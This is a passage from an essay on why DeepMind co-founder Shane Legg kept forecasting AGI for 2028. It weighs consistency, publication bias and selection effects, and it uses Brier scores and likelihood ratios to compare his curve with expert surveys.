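Even if Legg picked 2028 out of habit, he didn't keep pushing his date later as the years passed, as forecasters usually do. In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970, eight years after that guess, he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his first date.

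The full set of forecasts in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* shows a similar pattern. The correlation between the date of a forecast and the number of years it predicted until AI is slightly positive, at 0.13, so the predicted dates receded about as fast as time passed. If forecasters had been converging on a fixed date, later forecasts would have put AI fewer years away. But most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of one another, so they are weak evidence about longer trends.

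By December 2025, the date by which Legg gave AGI an even chance of arriving was about three years away. If he had wanted to keep his forecast safely distant, he would have moved the date long before then. This is a good answer to the charge that he would always say "twenty years", but it doesn't explain why he first chose a date that far away.

Consistency doesn't make his forecast more accurate. Kurzweil has also kept his date of 2029 for the Turing test since 1999, and Armstrong and Sotala quote him calling that prediction "consistent". AI Impacts notes that some reasonable probability curves look the same after time has passed, so a receding date isn't always a mistake. Keeping a date fixed is right only if enough good news has arrived to make up for the elapsed time.

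### A model whose premises held

Legg's supporters can argue that he kept his date because events kept unfolding as he had predicted. He expected growth in computing power and data to draw more people into the search for better algorithms, and it did.

Armstrong and Sotala were wary of arguments like his. They distinguished progress through "grind", meaning hard work and money, from progress that needs new insights. People are fairly good at predicting grind, but a forecast based on computing power works only if AI needs no further insights, or if computing power somehow produces them. They gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an insight whose arrival nobody could predict.

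AI systems helped prove it in November 2026, VentureBeat reported. That supports Legg's claim that more computing power helps people find things they couldn't find before. But it also supports what Armstrong and Sotala said about dates. Surveyed AI researchers had expected AI to take decades longer to solve a problem like this, and Todd, who follows AI closely, had given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

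They also proposed testing a model by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the model would still have worked. They concluded that Moore's law would survive most changes short of a major catastrophe or the end of the market economy. Legg's forecast is more fragile. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2027, chips would still have improved, but companies would probably have spent much less on training. Spending accounts for most of the growth in the computing power behind the largest models, so AGI would probably be further away, even though Legg's reasoning in 2009 would have been the same.

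His premises made an early date more likely but didn't imply 2028 specifically. He deserves credit for seeing where AI was heading when most researchers didn't, and that is a reason to take his views on AI seriously, but it doesn't explain why his forecast stayed the same.

### A range wide enough to absorb surprises

Almost nothing can contradict a very vague forecast. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1977 that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs and that "it'll take five to 500 years", a range so wide that he could have repeated it for the rest of his life without needing to change it.

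Legg's curve was much narrower, but for about half of the seventeen years it was nearly as safe. When 2018 ended without human-level AI, the curve's median should have moved by only about two months, which nobody would have noticed. The median of the wider curve that fits his answers to Kruel should have moved by more than a year, because that curve put more probability on very early dates.

Legg's later forecasts provide a test of this explanation. By December 2025, the passing of time alone would have pushed his even-chance date back by more than three years, but he was still saying 2028. A wide range therefore explains his consistency in the 2010s but not in the 2020s, when consistency would have been harder to maintain.

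### Attachment to a published number

People find it hard to abandon an estimate they have committed to. Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, asked people to estimate a quantity and gave them useful information about it. Some had to state an estimate before seeing the information, which they didn't know was coming, and could then revise it freely. Their final answers were further from what the information suggested than those of people who hadn't stated an early estimate, and they earned less money as a result.

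Falk and Zimmermann explain this by reputation. In their model, people choose between two options in public, receive new evidence, and choose again. Some of them know the right answer from the start and never need to switch, so switching marks a person as one of the others. Someone whose new evidence contradicts their first choice will still stick with it if

α × β ≥ 1 − 2*l*

Here α is the share of people who know the answer, β is how much the person cares about seeming to be one of them, and *l* is the chance that the first choice was right, given all the evidence. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the left side is 0.2, so the person won't switch as long as *l* is at least 0.4, even if they think their answer is 60 percent likely to be wrong.

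Audiences have a reason to reward consistency, because it goes with skill, as Falk and Zimmermann (2017) report in *Consistency as a Signal of Skills*. In another of their experiments, people who had to select someone for an estimation task preferred those whose earlier estimates had been more consistent, and the candidates became more consistent when someone was choosing among them. Fry therefore had a reason to admire Legg's consistency, but such praise also makes a forecast harder to change.

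Legg's record shows some signs of attachment to the year 2028. The year stayed the same while its meaning changed from a mean to an even-chance date, and the predicted event changed from "roughly human level" AI to minimal AGI. One would expect this from someone who remembers a number better than the calculation behind it. His 50 percent estimate is also suspiciously steady. It would be justified only if progress in AI had almost exactly offset the years that passed without AGI. A forecaster who recalculated every year would probably have said 40 or 60 percent at some point.

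There is also evidence that Legg isn't devoted to his old number. In 2022 he loosened the date to "2030-ish", and in November 2026 he raised his estimate of the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 to 65 percent. But raising it was easy, because it implied that he had been right all along, or even too cautious. A much better test would be whether he moves the date later if minimal AGI doesn't exist at the end of 2027.

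The most accurate forecasters change their estimates often and by small amounts, rather than keeping them consistent. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern in more than 400,000 predictions from a four-year tournament with almost 500 questions about world politics. Less skilled forecasters either confirmed their first judgment or made rare, large revisions. Legg did both, repeating 50 percent for years and then jumping to 65. The comparison is a little unfair to him, since news about elections and wars arrives much faster than news about AGI did in 2012. It is fairer for the years after ChatGPT, when there was plenty of news and he still didn't change his number.

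### How many dates were on offer

Many people besides DeepMind's founders have forecast when AGI would arrive. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. The roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated computing power, as Legg later did, and in 1988 expected personal computers to match the human brain by 2030.

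| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | 1950 | Computers pass a conversation test 30% of the time | 2000 |
| I. J. Good | 1962 | Machines take over the hardest scientific problems | 1978 |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | A personal computer has the power of a human brain | 2030 |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Intelligence greater than human | 2005 to 2030 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1999 | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 |
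| Jürgen Schmidhuber | 2007 | An "Omega point" in AI | 2040 |
| Shane Legg | 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | Most likely 2025, mean 2028 |

If AGI arrives around 2029, Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg will all look farsighted, and so will Moravec if people overlook that he was forecasting hardware. If it arrives around 2040, Schmidhuber will look farsighted instead. Someone was nearly certain to look right, even by chance. If 65 people, as many as there are predictions in the cleaned dataset, had each picked a year at random from this century, the chance that at least one of them would land within two years of the right date would be 1 − 0.95^65, or about 96 percent.

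People who volunteer a date in public are also an unusual group. AI Impacts compared public predictions with surveys of similar people and found that the survey dates were about a decade later. People with exciting views are probably more inclined to announce them.

Legg is better known than most of these forecasters partly because of the date he predicted and partly because he co-founded DeepMind. Someone who expects AGI in the 2020s is much more likely to start a company to build it than someone who expects it in 2100, so it isn't surprising that a founder of a leading laboratory forecast an early date.

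Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that accurately predicting an extreme event may indicate poor judgment. They derived this from a mathematical model and found support for it in two laboratory experiments and in forecasts by professionals. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who overreact to what they see make more extreme predictions, so they are overrepresented among those whose extreme predictions come true, although most of their other predictions fail.

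Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed it as "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but one would need to check all his other predictions to know whether he is a good forecaster.

Legg does fairly well on this point. He reviewed his predictions in public every year, and those that have come due were mostly only about two years too early. People who overreact also tend to change their minds a lot, and he didn't before November 2026. His consistency is good evidence that he at least wasn't reacting to each new trend in AI.

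A fair test for selection bias would be to choose the forecasters before the result is known. Kruel's interviews provide such a list, because he asked all his interviewees much the same questions within about a year. If AGI arrives, people should score everyone on that list, not only Legg.

### What a hit would prove

Most forecasts made ten or more years ahead are too vague to score, and few include a probability, according to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. Legg gave a probability, so it is possible to calculate how much credit he would deserve if AGI arrived when he predicted.

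A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock says one group in his forecasting tournament did 20 percent better than another, he apparently means its Brier score was 20 percent lower.

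For a forecast of 50 percent, the score is

(0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 if the event happens

(0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 if it doesn't

Legg's score for an even chance by the end of 2028 will be the same whether or not AGI arrives by then, but the scores of the people he disagreed with depend on the outcome. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey gave human-level machine intelligence a median 10 percent chance by 2022 and 50 percent by 2040. Spreading the difference evenly over those years gives about 23 percent by the end of 2028. They would score 0.59 if it arrived by then, which is worse than Legg's score, and 0.05 if it didn't, which is better.

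His score depends more on the outcome for his newer forecast, which gives minimal AGI a 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. He scores 0.12 if it does and 0.42 if it doesn't.

The Brier score treats the forecast as a single yes-or-no question. A better way to use the whole curve is to ask how much probability each forecaster had put on the years in which AGI actually arrives. Suppose it arrives between the start of 2026 and the end of 2030. Legg's original curve gave a 37 percent chance by the end of 2025 and 68 percent by the end of 2030, which leaves 31 percent for those five years. The survey's 40 percentage points between 2022 and 2040 come to 2.2 a year, or 11 percent for the five years. The ratio is

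31 ÷ 11 ≈ 2.8

AGI arriving in those years would therefore be 2.8 times as likely under Legg's curve as under the survey. If that happened, someone who had thought the two equally good guides should favor Legg's by 2.8 to 1, a 74 percent chance that his was better. That gain is real, but modest for a forecast that people would surely call amazing. The ratio is small because Legg spread his probability over many years. Even a forecaster who had been certain that AGI would arrive between 2026 and 2030 would have gained only a factor of nine over the survey.

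The answer depends on which of Legg's forecasts one compares, and with whom. The table also includes the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey and the attendees Sandberg and Bostrom polled at a 2011 Oxford conference, again with each group's probability spread evenly between the dates it gave.

| Probability for 2026 to 2030 | All of Müller and Bostrom's respondents (11%) | Most cited authors (8%) | Oxford conference (5%) |
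|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's curve with mean 2028 (31%) | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| Curve fitted to Legg's answers to Kruel (18%) | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.4 |

The lower row is arguably the fairer comparison, because Kruel asked Legg nearly the same question as the one in the surveys. On those answers, Legg would gain very little over Müller and Bostrom's respondents as a whole. He would gain most over the Oxford group, which had expected the longest wait.

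If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, that would count against Legg by a similar amount. The probability of that outcome was 72 percent in the survey and 32 percent on Legg's curve, a factor of about 2.2 in favor of the survey.

A correct forecast is even weaker evidence if the forecaster is chosen after the result is known. Someone who picks Legg out of ten early forecasters this way can't start from even odds, because any of the ten could have been the lucky one. If the chance that his curve was the best guide starts at 1 in 10, a factor of 2.8 raises it to only 24 percent. Three independent successes of the same strength would multiply the odds by about 22, but AGI can arrive only once.
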